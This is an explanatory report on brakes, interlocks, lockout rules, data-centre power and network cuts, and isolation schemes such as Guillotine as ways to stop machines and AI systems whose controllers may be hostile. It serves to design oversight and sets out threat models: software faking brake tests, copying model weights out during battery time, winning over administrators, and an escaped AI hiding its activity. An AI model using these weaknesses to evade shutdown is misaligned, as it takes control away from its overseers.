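Otis's catch responds only to a slack rope, so it protects passengers from a broken rope but not from a bad command. If a controller drove the platform steadily into the floor, the rope would stay tight all the way down and the catches would not engage the teeth.

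### Brakes that the load operates

Some hoists contain a mechanical load brake, which combines a ratchet with friction discs and a screw thread. The ratchet wheel sits between the discs, and the pawl lets it turn only in the hoisting direction. When the motor stops, the load starts to turn the gears backwards. This tightens the screw, which clamps the discs against the ratchet wheel, and the pawl holds the wheel. A heavier load clamps the discs harder. To lower the load, the motor turns the screw the other way, which loosens the clamp slightly. As the load moves down, it tightens the clamp again, so it can descend only about as fast as the motor turns.

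The load itself applies this kind of brake, so the brake needs no coil or wiring. A program that controls the motor can still lower the load, but the brake is a useful limit because the program can't make the load fall freely while the brake is in good order.

Most published criticism of load brakes comes from companies with products to sell. Detroit Hoist (2016), which makes its own version, writes that the small discs in traditional load brakes run in oil and need high pressure, which wears them. It adds that the screw can jam so tightly that the motor needs its peak torque to free it, and that a failure can break the gear train and drop the load. *Load Brake Got You Down?* (2023), from R&M Materials Handling, which promotes a hoist without a load brake, agrees about the maintenance. It adds that the friction material is hard to inspect and that a load brake gives no extra safety if something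 fails between it and the load. The two companies compete, so their agreement on wear and maintenance is fairly good evidence.

R&M expects a load brake to be able to hold the load independently of the holding brake, while Detroit Hoist says the traditional kind acts too slowly to count as a holding brake and only controls the descent. To test a particular load brake, Hermanowski, a technical trainer at the crane company Konecranes, lifts nearly a full load a few inches off the floor and releases the holding brake by hand. If the load stays put or sinks slowly, the load brake is working. If the load falls freely, the load brake needs cleaning or rebuilding.

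A one-way clutch does the same job as a ratchet but doesn't have to turn back to the next tooth before it locks. In Braden's hoist, small cams called sprags sit between an inner ring on the motor shaft and an outer ring attached to a spring-applied brake. During hoisting, the sprags lean over and the shaft turns freely while the brake stays fully on. When hoisting stops, the load starts to turn the shaft back, and the sprags roll upright and wedge the two rings together. The brake is already set, so there is no delay while a coil loses its magnetism. Detroit Hoist uses a similar device with up to 37 locking elements and says that it locks within one degree, compared with up to 15 degrees for the 24-tooth wheel.

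A program operating the Braden hoist's control valve could lower the load with a single command, because the hydraulic pressure that drives the motor also opens the brake before the motor can turn. Braden also offers an optional ratchet and pawl on the drum. Unlike the brake on the motor shaft, a lock on the drum can hold the load even if the clutch or gears fail.

### Friction or teeth

The brake in the earlier example started to turn if the motor pushed downwards with a quarter of the torque needed to lift the load. A pawl would hold even if the motor pushed downwards with the full lifting torque. The force on the tooth would double to about 29,000 newtons, but nothing would move unless a part broke. This is a clear advantage of a pawl over a brake when a program might drive the motor into the lock.

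A friction brake is better than a pawl at stopping a moving load. It spreads the stop over a distance, and if overloaded it usually slips before it breaks. Each stop from speed wears away some of its lining. A pawl loses little metal if it engages only when the ratchet is at rest, but a rounded tip can change the direction of the tooth's push, and a crack can make the pawl fail suddenly. The Army manual calls for replacing a pawl that is worn down, cracked or broken.

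A pawl is also easier to check than a disc brake. An inspector can look at an exposed pawl and see whether it sits fully in the gap. On a hand winch, the inspector can also listen. Dutton-Lainson, which makes hand winches, says cranking should produce a loud, sharp click, and a very soft one may mean someone has fitted the ratchet wheel backwards. Disc brakes are usually enclosed. Manitowoc says there is no physical way to check the ones on the 31000, so each needs a weekly test in which the operator disconnects the brake's release valve and drives the motor against the closed brake to see if it slips.

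On the MLC650 crane, Manitowoc has mechanics set the pawl's position switch to trip when the pawl is fully out of the teeth. A pawl stuck halfway would leave the switch in the same state as one seated properly, so the crane's computer may not detect a problem that a person standing next to the pawl could see.

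## Brakes and power cut-offs on machines run by learned controllers

A robot arm has much the same problem as a hoist, because gravity pulls on every raised joint. A learned controller running the arm typically takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs new target positions many times a second. Electronic drives turn those targets into motor currents and, as on a hoist, open the brakes whenever a command to move arrives.

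Factories used brakes and power cut-offs to stop machines long before learned controllers existed. Most of their safety equipment works the same way regardless of why a machine moves, so it suits a controller whose workings nobody can interpret. But some of this equipment now contains software, and all of it is designed on the assumption that a stopped machine is safe.

### From the button to the brake

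Suppose a trained model is swinging an arm towards someone and a colleague hits the emergency stop. On a typical modern arm or hoist, these steps follow:

| Step | What happens | Where there is software |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop button | The button latches and forces two contacts open | None |
| Safety relay | The relay loses its input current and opens its own contacts | None in a plain relay; a program if a safety controller replaces it |
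| Safe torque off | The drive can no longer make the motor produce torque | None in simple drives; a separate safety program in many others |
| Safe brake control | A safety output cuts the current to the brake coil | As for safe torque off |
| Brake | Springs close the brake | None |

A drive makes torque by switching transistors on and off thousands of times a second, in a pattern that makes the motor's magnetic field rotate. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals by a path separate from the control program. The program can go on calculating patterns, but they no longer reach the transistors. The drive itself stays live, with both the mains voltage and its internal voltage still present, according to a Schneider Electric drive manual.

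Safe brake control is the brake's equivalent of safe torque off for the motor. ABB's *Typical safety functions* describes it as a safe output signal for a mechanical holding brake, and lists cranes, winches and hoists among the machines that need one. The function is the modern version of a second contact in series with the brake coil.

This chain passes the first test because each step is triggered by the loss of a current. Once someone has pressed the button, the chain can also pass the second test. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the stop command must persist until someone deliberately disengages the device, and disengaging it may permit a restart but must not cause one. A learned controller cannot release the button unless it also runs a second robot within reach of it. Using a button that needs a key to unlatch would prevent the second robot from releasing it.

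As with the series contact, though, the controller has full use of the motors and brakes until someone presses the button. Some safety functions act without a person. ABB describes one called safely limited speed, which monitors the motor and triggers a stop if it turns too fast. Others keep an arm inside a fixed region. Such limits restrict a learned controller without anyone having to judge what it is trying to do, but they respond only to what they measure, so an arm that moves slowly and stays inside its region can still pour the wrong chemical into a tank.

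### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* matches each with a function built into drives:

- **Category 0** (safe torque off): the motor loses its torque at once, and the machine coasts or falls.
- **Category 1** (safe stop 1): the drive slows the machine to a standstill under power and then removes the torque.
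- **Category 2** (safe stop 2): the drive slows the machine to a standstill and keeps the power on to hold it there.

A category 2 stop is a poor way to hold a load because it relies on the motor. The Machinery Regulation allows it for operational reasons, provided the stop is monitored and maintained. IEC 60204-1 doesn't allow it for an emergency stop.

Category 1 is gentler on the machine, but it relies on the drive's ordinary program to slow the machine down. In a common version, a safety timer removes the torque after a fixed delay whether or not the machine has slowed. With a delay of half a second, an arm moving at 1 metre per second could travel another half metre, or further if compromised software sped it up. Better versions also measure the deceleration and cut the torque early if the machine isn't slowing as it should. Category 0 cuts the torque immediately, which makes it the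 obvious choice against compromised software on a machine that coasts to rest on level ground, but on a hoist it releases the load.

### Why removing torque is not holding

Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes safe torque off as a way to help prevent an unintended start, not as a way to stop a motor. When the function triggers, the motor loses torque immediately but the brake takes time to close, so nothing holds a hanging load in between.

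Take a load descending at 0.5 metres per second that loses motor torque 0.1 seconds before the brake bites. Ignoring the inertia of the motor and gears, it falls

0.5 × 0.1 + ½ × 9.8 × 0.1² ≈ 0.1 metres

and reaches 0.5 + 9.8 × 0.1, or about 1.5 metres per second. The brake then has to stop a load with almost nine times the energy of motion it had before. If the brake is rated at 125 percent of the load's torque, it can slow the load at only about 2.5 metres per second squared, so the load sinks another 0.45 metres. The whole stop takes about 0.55 metres. Had the brake bitten at once, it would have taken 0.05.

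A load on a real hoist would fall less far than this, because it also has to spin up the motor and gears. Slowing the hoist beforehand has a limited effect, because gravity accounts for most of the load's speed. Even from a cautious starting speed of 0.1 metres per second, the load in the calculation would fall 6 centimetres before the brake engaged.

The remedy is to close the brake before removing the motor torque, which requires a category 1 stop and some reliance on the drive. Where that reliance is unacceptable, the brakes must be fast and strong enough to catch a falling load. Schneider Electric tells designers that only a suitable external brake can meet a safety objective of holding a suspended load. The drive maker STOBER reports that German guidance suggests a second, redundant brake wherever a person could be even partly beneath a vertical axis, and recommends regular brake tests.

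In a brake test, the drive typically pushes the motor against the closed brake and checks that the shaft stays still. A drive with compromised software could report a test it never ran, so it is worth having a person or a separate sensor monitor the arm during the test, at least occasionally.

Under the European Machinery Regulation, a power failure must not cause any moving part of a machine, or any piece it is holding, to fall. The requirement for held pieces is easy to overlook. If a robot has excellent brakes in every joint but a gripper that stays shut only while current flows, a power cut will stop the arm, but the gripper will open and drop the casting it was holding.

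Some lightweight arms lock their joints with a pin instead of a friction brake. A spring pushes the pin into the path of a toothed ring on the motor shaft, and a solenoid withdraws it. If the ring has 12 teeth, the motor can turn up to 30 degrees before a tooth meets the pin. Through 100:1 gearing, that moves the joint at most 0.3 degrees, or about 5 millimetres at the end of a one-metre arm. The lock is small, light and strong, but, as with a pawl, a program that controls both the motor and the solenoid can release it.

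A pin also makes it harder to free someone whom a stopped arm has trapped against a table, because a strong person can sometimes force a friction brake to slip, but not a pin. Designers may add a manual release, but this creates another way for the joint to drop.

### The lockout rule

US workplace law has a rule close to the second test. The lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, applies when workers service a machine and could be hurt if it started or released stored energy. Before they begin, someone must operate an energy-isolating device and lock it. The copy of the rule published by Iowa State University (2019) defines an energy-isolating device as a mechanical device that "physically prevents the transmission or release of energy". Manually operated circuit breakers, disconnect switches, line valves and blocks qualify, but push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices don't.

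J. J. Keller's *Power buttons not energy isolating devices* explains that turning a machine off at its power switch or pressing its emergency stop isn't enough to isolate it from its energy supply. Safe torque off seems to fail for the same reason, since it acts on signals inside a drive that is still live. The lockout rule isolates the worker from everything upstream of the lock, including any program. It was meant to protect against faulty relays and careless colleagues, but a padlocked disconnect switch works just as well against a hostile controller.

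The rule also covers energy stored in the machine. On a hoist, opening the disconnect switch cuts the power but leaves the load hanging, so workers have to lower it or put a block under it.

The lockout rule is a limited model for stopping AI. It is for planned work on a machine that has already stopped, and it depends on a person walking over with a padlock, so it can't stop an arm in mid-swing. It is better suited to keeping a machine off for hours or weeks while somebody finds out what went wrong.

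The exclusion of control-circuit devices may not last. OSHA asked in *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2019) for evidence on whether newer devices of this kind could be safe enough and how the rule should treat robots. An agenda entry reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November* set November 2026 as the date for a proposed rule. The entry lists the change as deregulatory and includes the argument that the present rule unjustifiably impedes innovation now that manufacturers build computer-based controls into their machines.

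There is a reasonable case for OSHA accepting control-circuit devices. A good safety circuit has duplicate channels and checks itself, and workers may use a convenient device more consistently than a distant padlock. But the usual reliability figures for these circuits describe random faults, not how often deliberate attempts to make the circuit fail would succeed. If OSHA accepts these devices, it could keep the resemblance to the second test by accepting only those that no other program can reach.

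### Therac-25

Two well-known cases show what happens when a safeguard loses its independence. The older one involves no attacker.

The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with beams of electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks, which block operation in an unsafe state, and independent circuits that monitored the beam. The manufacturer, AECL, decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

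AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and did not justify the number.

After the Therac-25 accidents, related flaws were found in the Therac-20's software. Nobody had recognised them because the Therac-20's hardware interlocks had prevented any injuries. The Therac-25 had similar faults but no independent interlocks. The comparison resembles an experiment, though not a clean one, because the machines differed in other ways, and Leveson and Turner warn against assigning an accident to a single cause. Still, the difference in outcome is hard to explain without the interlocks.

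It also shows that a good hold can hide the faults it protects against. An operator who relies on one should record every time it acts and find out why.

AECL added a hardware circuit to the Therac-25 that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. According to the *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, reviewers found no faulty path in the code that controlled scanning and energy selection. They still couldn't be confident in the code, because it was complex and their time was short, so the company fitted interlocks that didn't depend on the computer. The case for adding such hardware without first finding a fault is stronger for a learned controller, because a trained model is far harder to read than that code was.

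In *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after that machine's accidents, Leveson (2017) said that software still often replaces standard hardware backups and often controls those that remain. Her second point applies to a hoist whose spring-applied brake opens on a command from the drive's program.

### Triton

The 2017 Triton attack targeted the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, computers whose only function is to shut the plant down when something dangerous happens. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute. The attackers moved from the plant's office network through its operations network to the safety system, where they installed software that altered the controllers' programs in memory. This gave them complete remote control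 of the safety system, so they could have kept it from acting in an emergency.

The controllers had a physical key switch with "program" and "run" positions, and engineers were supposed to be able to load new logic only in "program". Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, citing the security company Dragos, reports that the key was in the program position during the attack. Somebody had probably left it there for convenience, so loading new logic no longer required a person on site to turn the key. The safety system was also connected to the operations network, against recommended practice.

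According to an official analysis quoted in Chemical Facility Security News (2018), the malware, once installed, could run its own code on the controller whatever the position of the key. That suggests the key didn't physically break any circuit needed for changing the program. The controller's internal software presumably read the key's position and acted on it, until attackers replaced part of that software.

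A designer who puts a key in a release path should therefore check how it is wired, which can't be seen from the front of the cabinet. If the key opens the wire that feeds a brake coil, no program can undo it, but if the key is only an input to a program, it offers little protection once that program is compromised.

The plant still shut down automatically into its safe state, because bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several of the safety controllers detected. The safety system therefore passed the first test despite failing the second. This was lucky, because it depended on the attackers' mistakes, and the FBI reports that they later broke into a file server again to learn how the facility had responded.

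For a robot with a learned controller, the case is a reason not to treat a separate safety computer as independent merely because it sits in its own box. If the model, or anyone who has broken into the model's computer, can reach the safety controller over a network and reprogram it, the two can fail together. Among other measures, the FBI recommends isolated networks for safety systems, regular audits of the physical keys, and one-way links for applications that need to read safety data. With a one-way link, a learned controller can receive the signal that a guard is open but can't send anything back. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also advised removing the key and locking it away, and having an alarm that goes off whenever the key is in the program position.

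### Machines that are dangerous when stopped

Brakes hold a robot arm bolted to the floor in place, but they may not keep a walking robot upright. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* explains that two-legged and four-legged robots need continuous active control to balance. If safe torque off activates while a humanoid is mid-stride, its legs fold and it falls.

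Brakes in the joints don't solve this, because a robot whose joints lock in mid-stride topples over. If we treat the robot as a uniform rod 1.7 metres long that pivots at the feet, its head would hit the ground at about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. With a mass of 60 kilograms, it would release around 500 joules in the fall, so a bystander might well be safer if it had kept walking.

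A report on the *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* notes that companies using humanoids currently have to bear the risk of injury and damage from falls themselves. A better way to stop a humanoid is to have it crouch or sit down before cutting the power. Under IEC 60204-1 this is a category 1 stop, but it is a demanding one because something has to keep the robot balanced on the way down. If only the learned controller can do that, the stop depends on the same software it is meant to stop.

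A robot with four legs or a wide wheeled base is much less likely to fall when stopped, because it can rest on its feet or wheels with its joints locked. This is a strong reason to avoid two-legged designs for work close to people. During tests, operators can instead hang a humanoid from an overhead line held by a winch.

A car's brakes can stop and hold it almost anywhere, but that place may be a motorway lane or a level crossing. Moving the car somewhere safer also has risks. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. In that case a brake that stayed on would have been safer than software programmed to pull over after a crash.

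An aircraft in flight can't use a holding brake. A small drone that loses motor power at 50 metres hits the ground at about 110 kilometres an hour, ignoring air resistance. Cutting the power can still be the right choice over an empty field, but never over a crowd. A spring-loaded parachute that opens when the power fails would be closer to a winch brake, because it needs no command, although the landing spot would then depend on the wind.

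The European Union's rules make some allowance for machines like these. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and a machine doesn't need one if the stop wouldn't reduce the risk. The rules also require emergency stops to back up other safeguards, not replace them.

### Fallback controllers

When a machine can't simply stop, another controller has to take over from the learned one. This is usually a much simpler fallback program that can do one thing, such as bring a vehicle to rest or sit a robot down. A monitor determines when to switch to it.

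The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still succeed. For a cart moving at speed v towards a wall, with a switching delay t and a braking deceleration a, the distance it needs is

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance d is 1.2 metres. A monitor designed for compromised software must also allow for the worst the controller could do during the delay. If the controller could accelerate the cart at 2 metres per second squared until the switch takes effect, the distance would rise to about 1.4 metres.

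This arrangement works well for a cart. An engineer can write the condition in one line, and the monitor checks only the speed and the distance, so it doesn't matter how large or unreadable the model is. A humanoid on a staircase has no comparably short formula, because whether it can still sit down safely depends on the position and speed of every joint, the grip of its feet and what it is carrying. The monitor then becomes a substantial program, and the fallback may be another trained model.

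The arrangement has costs even when the programs are simple:

- The fallback needs power, so cutting the supply is no longer an acceptable first response. The machine needs a protected battery or a second supply.
- The monitor needs sensors. If it shares them with the learned controller, one dirty camera or one falsified signal can mislead both, which is a common-cause failure.
- The switch between the two controllers becomes part of the release path. If software can switch control back to the learned controller, compromised software may be able to do it as well.
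- A monitor that switches too readily will interrupt useful work, and its owner will be tempted to loosen it.

A spring-applied brake has no monitor, fallback controller, sensors or switch. Each of these makes the third test harder to pass because an inspector has to check it too, though checking simple logic is at least feasible. It seems sensible to use a fallback controller only where a plain stop would be dangerous, and to end its manoeuvre with a mechanical hold. Once a robot has sat down, for example, cutting its torque and locking its joints prevents its software from moving it.

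### Rules and standards in late 2026

Standards bodies recognise the use of conventional safeguards for AI systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers the use of AI inside safety functions and the use of non-AI safety functions to protect equipment that an AI controls. It is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements. A more detailed series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to follow. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the second part includes the same conventional safeguards. The third part contains examples, and the comment period for a committee draft closed in April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record.

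Standards for walking robots are further behind. When BSI, the British standards body, published the proposal for ISO 25785-1, no international safety standard covered industrial robots that balance themselves, though companies were already using them. Novanta reports that work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. By June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft, so a finished standard before 2028 looks unlikely. The revised standard for service robots, ISO 13482, was closer to publication, as ISO listed it as a final draft awaiting approval. Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* describes China's national standard for humanoids as the only complete one, but this is a trade site's summary and not strong evidence of what the standard requires.

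The European Union has the most developed law, a Machinery Regulation that replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Several of its requirements suit learned controllers well. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during learning.

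The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", and warns that the term covers far more than many technologists would assume. An engineer might take it to mean a model that keeps learning in use, and exclude one whose parameters are fixed before delivery.

Some of these products require independent assessment. A summary from the European Parliament lists safety components that use machine learning, and machinery with such systems embedded in it. Both entries concern machine learning that performs a safety function, so they probably wouldn't cover a learned controller that only steers an arm while conventional circuits keep people safe. This gives manufacturers a useful incentive to keep trained models out of the safety chain, but it may also mean that nobody outside the company has to examine the model that moves the arm.

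The European Union changed the rules again in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took machinery out of the main part of the AI Act and instructed the European Commission to add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, describes the aim in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) as reorganising the obligations rather than removing them, but adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

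One question for the Commission is whom the machine needs protection from. The present text requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by "third parties", such as the Triton attackers. It also requires that errors in the control logic not lead to hazardous situations, as they did in the Therac-25. A trained model that works against its operator is neither a third party nor an error in the ordinary sense, so a manufacturer could comply with both clauses without considering such a model.

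## Cutting power and network links in a data centre

Most AI systems run on servers in data centres and have no joints to lock. A data centre supplies thousands of computers with electricity, cooling and network connections. An operator can stop the AI systems by cutting the electricity, or leave them running and cut the network cables through which they affect anything outside. A winch holds its load when it loses power, but data-centre designers have worked for decades to keep the computers running when the grid fails.

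### From the grid to the rack

Electricity arrives on a high-voltage line, and transformers lower its voltage. It then passes through four groups of equipment:

1. The main switchgear, cabinets of large circuit breakers that connect the building either to the grid or to its own diesel generators.
2. An uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, which feeds the computers from batteries when the incoming voltage drops.
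3. Distribution panels, with a smaller breaker for each group of racks.
4. The racks, where power supplies produce the low direct voltage that chips use.

Many sites build this path twice and connect each server to both, so that either can fail without stopping a program.

A data centre's backup batteries only have to cover a brief disturbance or, in a longer outage, the time until a generator starts, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the continent's grid. Operators commonly size the batteries for five to fifteen minutes at full load, and a diesel generator usually takes over in well under a minute. Some sites use a heavy flywheel instead of batteries. It stores only seconds' worth of energy, enough for a clutch to start and connect a diesel engine.

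After its grid connection is cut, a data centre can run on generators until their fuel runs out. The Uptime Institute, whose ratings many operators follow, requires at least twelve hours' worth on site, and some operators keep enough for several days. At roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per litre of diesel, a site drawing 100 megawatts needs about 300,000 litres for twelve hours, or about ten road tankers' worth. Authorities could also block fuel deliveries, but they would then have to wait for the fuel on site to be used up.

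### Backup power in Virginia

On July 10, 2024, data centres in Virginia drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched from the grid to backup power. A failed lightning arrestor on a transmission line had caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. NERC found that the data centres' own controls had made the switch and that no utility equipment had disconnected them.

Most of that load disconnected from the grid at the third dip, sixteen seconds after the first. Some data centres have a control that counts dips and typically switches the site to backup power after three within a minute, until staff manually reconnect it. About 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours. Much like the holds on a winch, this control engages by itself and must be released deliberately, but it keeps the computers running.

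A larger transfer followed on July 22, 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from the grid operator PJM and the utility Dominion. A conductor on a line in northern Virginia pulled free of its sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made it overheat. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. This drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of load to disconnect about a minute later. PJM puts the net drop at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest of its kind in the operator's history. A similar event in February 2025 involved about 1,500 megawatts.

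*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), also cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running without the grid. These events are good evidence that many sites can switch to backup power quickly and at the same time. They are weaker evidence of how long a site could keep running after a deliberate cut, because in Virginia the grid was still available, and in 2026 the customers returned to it within 30 minutes.

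US officials seem to expect backup generators to cope with longer periods. Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, reports that the department wanted East Coast sites to free grid power for residents' air conditioning. Some operators are also building their own generation "behind the meter", on the customer's side of the utility connection, as Farney (2026) describes in *Data Center Private Power*. The utility's switch may not control the main supply at a site like that.

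Cutting a data centre's grid connection fails the first test, because backup generators keep the computers running. It is roughly like cutting power to a hoist when a diesel engine would then start and hold the brake open. The cut also gives any compromised software on the computers hours of warning.

The 2026 event is more encouraging about the side effects of a sudden shutdown. PJM's total load fell by almost 4 percent within about a minute, and the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.092 hertz. Operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and PJM reports no significant effect on reliability. The second wave still warrants some caution, because disconnecting one group of data centres can disturb the voltage enough to make others disconnect too.

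### Where to make the cut

How long the computers survive a cut depends on where it is:

| Place of the cut | What still supplies the computers | Roughly how long |
|---|---|---|
| The utility's line | Batteries, then generators | Hours or days |
| Between the switchgear and the UPS | Batteries | Minutes |
| Between a central UPS and the racks | Only batteries in the racks, if there are any | Under a second without them |
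| Inside the rack, after any battery | Nothing | Under a second |

The number of breakers varies even more than the time. According to NERC, a central UPS typically handles 2 to 5 megawatts, whereas the small units that some sites put in each rack handle 3 to 4 kilowatts. A 100-megawatt site therefore needs 20 to 50 central units, or at least 25,000 small ones. Fitting a trustworthy breaker after every small unit would be expensive. Opening the large breakers upstream and waiting a few minutes for the batteries to drain is much cheaper, provided that running for those extra minutes does no harm.

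Whichever place the designer chooses, the cut has to cover both supply paths. A server with two power supplies runs perfectly well on one.

### The emergency power-off button

Many computer rooms already have an emergency power-off button, usually near an exit, that disconnects the computers from both the grid and the backup (UPS) batteries. It normally also stops the room's own cooling and ventilation. Its main purpose is to protect firefighters, because the batteries could otherwise keep the equipment live after someone has switched off the mains.

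In the United States, Article 645 of the National Electrical Code allows easier wiring methods in computer rooms, for instance under raised floors, if the room meets several conditions. One is a means of disconnecting the equipment and its cooling. The article is optional, so an operator who follows the code's general wiring requirements instead can leave this disconnect out. The article also relaxes the requirement for some critical systems with trained staff always on site.

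Operators often prefer to leave out the emergency power-off button. An owner may pay for two supply paths, batteries and generators, and then lose all of them because a visitor mistook the button for the door release or a technician hit it with a ladder. Reliability engineers see the button as a source of common-cause failure. Where a room does have one, it usually sits under a cover, sometimes with an alarm that sounds when the cover lifts. The button's ability to cut all power at once worries operators, but it is also what anyone trying to stop an AI system quickly would want.

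A data centre's emergency power-off button may not work like a machine's emergency stop. Pressing it commonly sends current to a shunt trip, a coil that releases the breaker's latch. If the control wire has broken or the control supply is dead, pressing the button does nothing. An undervoltage release instead uses a coil to hold the latch against a spring for as long as current flows. When the current stops, the spring trips the breaker, just as a spring-applied brake engages when it loses power. Operators may understandably prefer the shunt trip, because with an undervoltage release a single loose wire can cut power to the whole room.

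Whether software can undo the cut depends on the breaker. A small breaker stays open until someone moves its handle. Large breakers often have a motor that winds a closing spring and a coil that releases it, so an electrical signal can close them. In many buildings, the power-management software can send that signal over the network. A breaker with these parts fails the second test unless something blocks the closing circuit.

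### A power hold that someone has to reclose on site

Electricians have long had the parts for a better hold. It would need:

- breakers with undervoltage releases on every path to the computers, placed after the generators and, if minutes matter, after the batteries
- no motor or closing coil on those breakers, or a lockout relay that keeps the closing circuit open until someone turns a handle
- a padlock or captive key that keeps each breaker open, with the key somewhere other than the control room
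- no other route for the current, such as a cross-connection between the two supply paths that software can close.

Redundant supply paths make a data centre hard to stop, but they also let staff test such a hold without interrupting work. Staff would open the breakers on one path while the other carried the load, check that the current had stopped, close the breakers by hand and then repeat the test on the other path. Only a test of both paths together would reveal a forgotten cross-connection, and that test would cause an outage.

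*Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (Rosenfeld, 2026) proposes "dumb, mechanical" breakers with no internet connection that trip automatically in an emergency. Leaving out the connection is sensible, but making the breakers trip automatically is harder. An ordinary breaker trips on excess current, and a server running a hostile model draws much the same current as one running a harmless model. So either a person or a device has to detect the emergency, or the breaker has to trip whenever someone stops renewing a signal.

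### Cutting the network first

If a data centre switches to batteries when its power is cut, compromised software may detect the change and have time to send out a copy of a model. At two bytes per parameter, the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 take up 810 gigabytes. A link of 10 gigabits per second could send them out in about 11 minutes, and many batteries last that long. A link of 100 gigabits per second could do it in about 65 seconds. The network links should therefore be cut before the power, or at the same time.

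Most operators would disconnect a network by sending a command to a router, which is a computer and may be compromised. Unplugging the fibres is safer, and someone inside the building can do it quickly if they are labelled. But a large site may have cables from several carriers, and a separate connection that engineers use when the main network is down. That connection is sometimes a mobile-phone modem, which has no cable leaving the building.

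An optical switch could work like a spring-applied brake on a fibre link, using current to let light through and springing back to a blocked position without it. Network engineers more often want traffic to continue when equipment loses power. Some monitoring equipment on these links, for example, contains a bypass that connects the fibre straight through if the equipment's power fails.

A network cut leaves the computers running, so investigators can still examine the model's memory, which a power cut would erase. But the model can also go on computing, and one forgotten cable can reconnect it.

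### Guillotine's switches and voters

The most detailed plan for combining these cuts is the physical layer of *Guillotine*. Mickens and colleagues define six levels of isolation:

1. **Standard:** the model works normally, under supervision.
2. **Probation:** the system restricts or logs more of its inputs and outputs.
3. **Severed:** the model loses all its connections, but its processors stay on so that others can inspect them.
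4. **Offline:** every processor loses power, and switches physically disconnect the network and power cables in a way that can be reversed.
5. **Decapitation:** the system damages the cables, so that somebody has to replace them by hand.
6. **Immolation:** fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment.

A control console carries out the changes between levels. The console and the processors that supervise the model regularly exchange a short signal, called a heartbeat. If either side stops receiving it, the system goes offline. This is the opposite of how the backup supply works, since here losing the signal causes a stop. The design doesn't specify whether the switches need power or a working console to disconnect the cables. If they do, a fault in either could leave the model connected. Switches that spring open when they lose their own power would pass the first test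 more convincingly.

The supervising software can move the model only to a stricter isolation level, and people have to approve a looser one. Seven administrators share the console, and it takes three of them to tighten the isolation and five to relax it. If a manipulative model wins over four administrators, they can't release it, and the other three can still shut it down. A model that wins over five can get its isolation relaxed, and the remaining two administrators are too few to tighten it.

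If each of the seven administrators had an independent 10 percent chance of being won over, the chance of at least five being won over would be about 1 in 5,700. But it is doubtful that the chances are independent, because the administrators probably work for one employer, read the same reports and talk to each other. A single well-made lie might convince them all. Choosing people from different organisations and giving them separate sources of information would help.

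Once five administrators agree, the offline level can apparently be undone from the console, without anyone touching a cable. A special security module checks the votes, so the hold is only as reliable as that module. Decapitation ruins some cable but is closer to a hold that needs someone on site to release it. A padlock on an open breaker gives much the same protection and costs less to undo.

*Guillotine* is an untested design from a workshop paper. Mickens and colleagues report no trial of the switches, the heartbeat or the voting, so nobody knows how often a lost heartbeat would shut the system down needlessly.

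### Who would pull the plug

Colgan and colleagues ask how US authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with the most precise at the bottom and the bluntest at the top:

| Rung | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
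| 2 | Disconnect voluntarily and revoke credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, building operator | Many firms must act, and one missed path is a problem |
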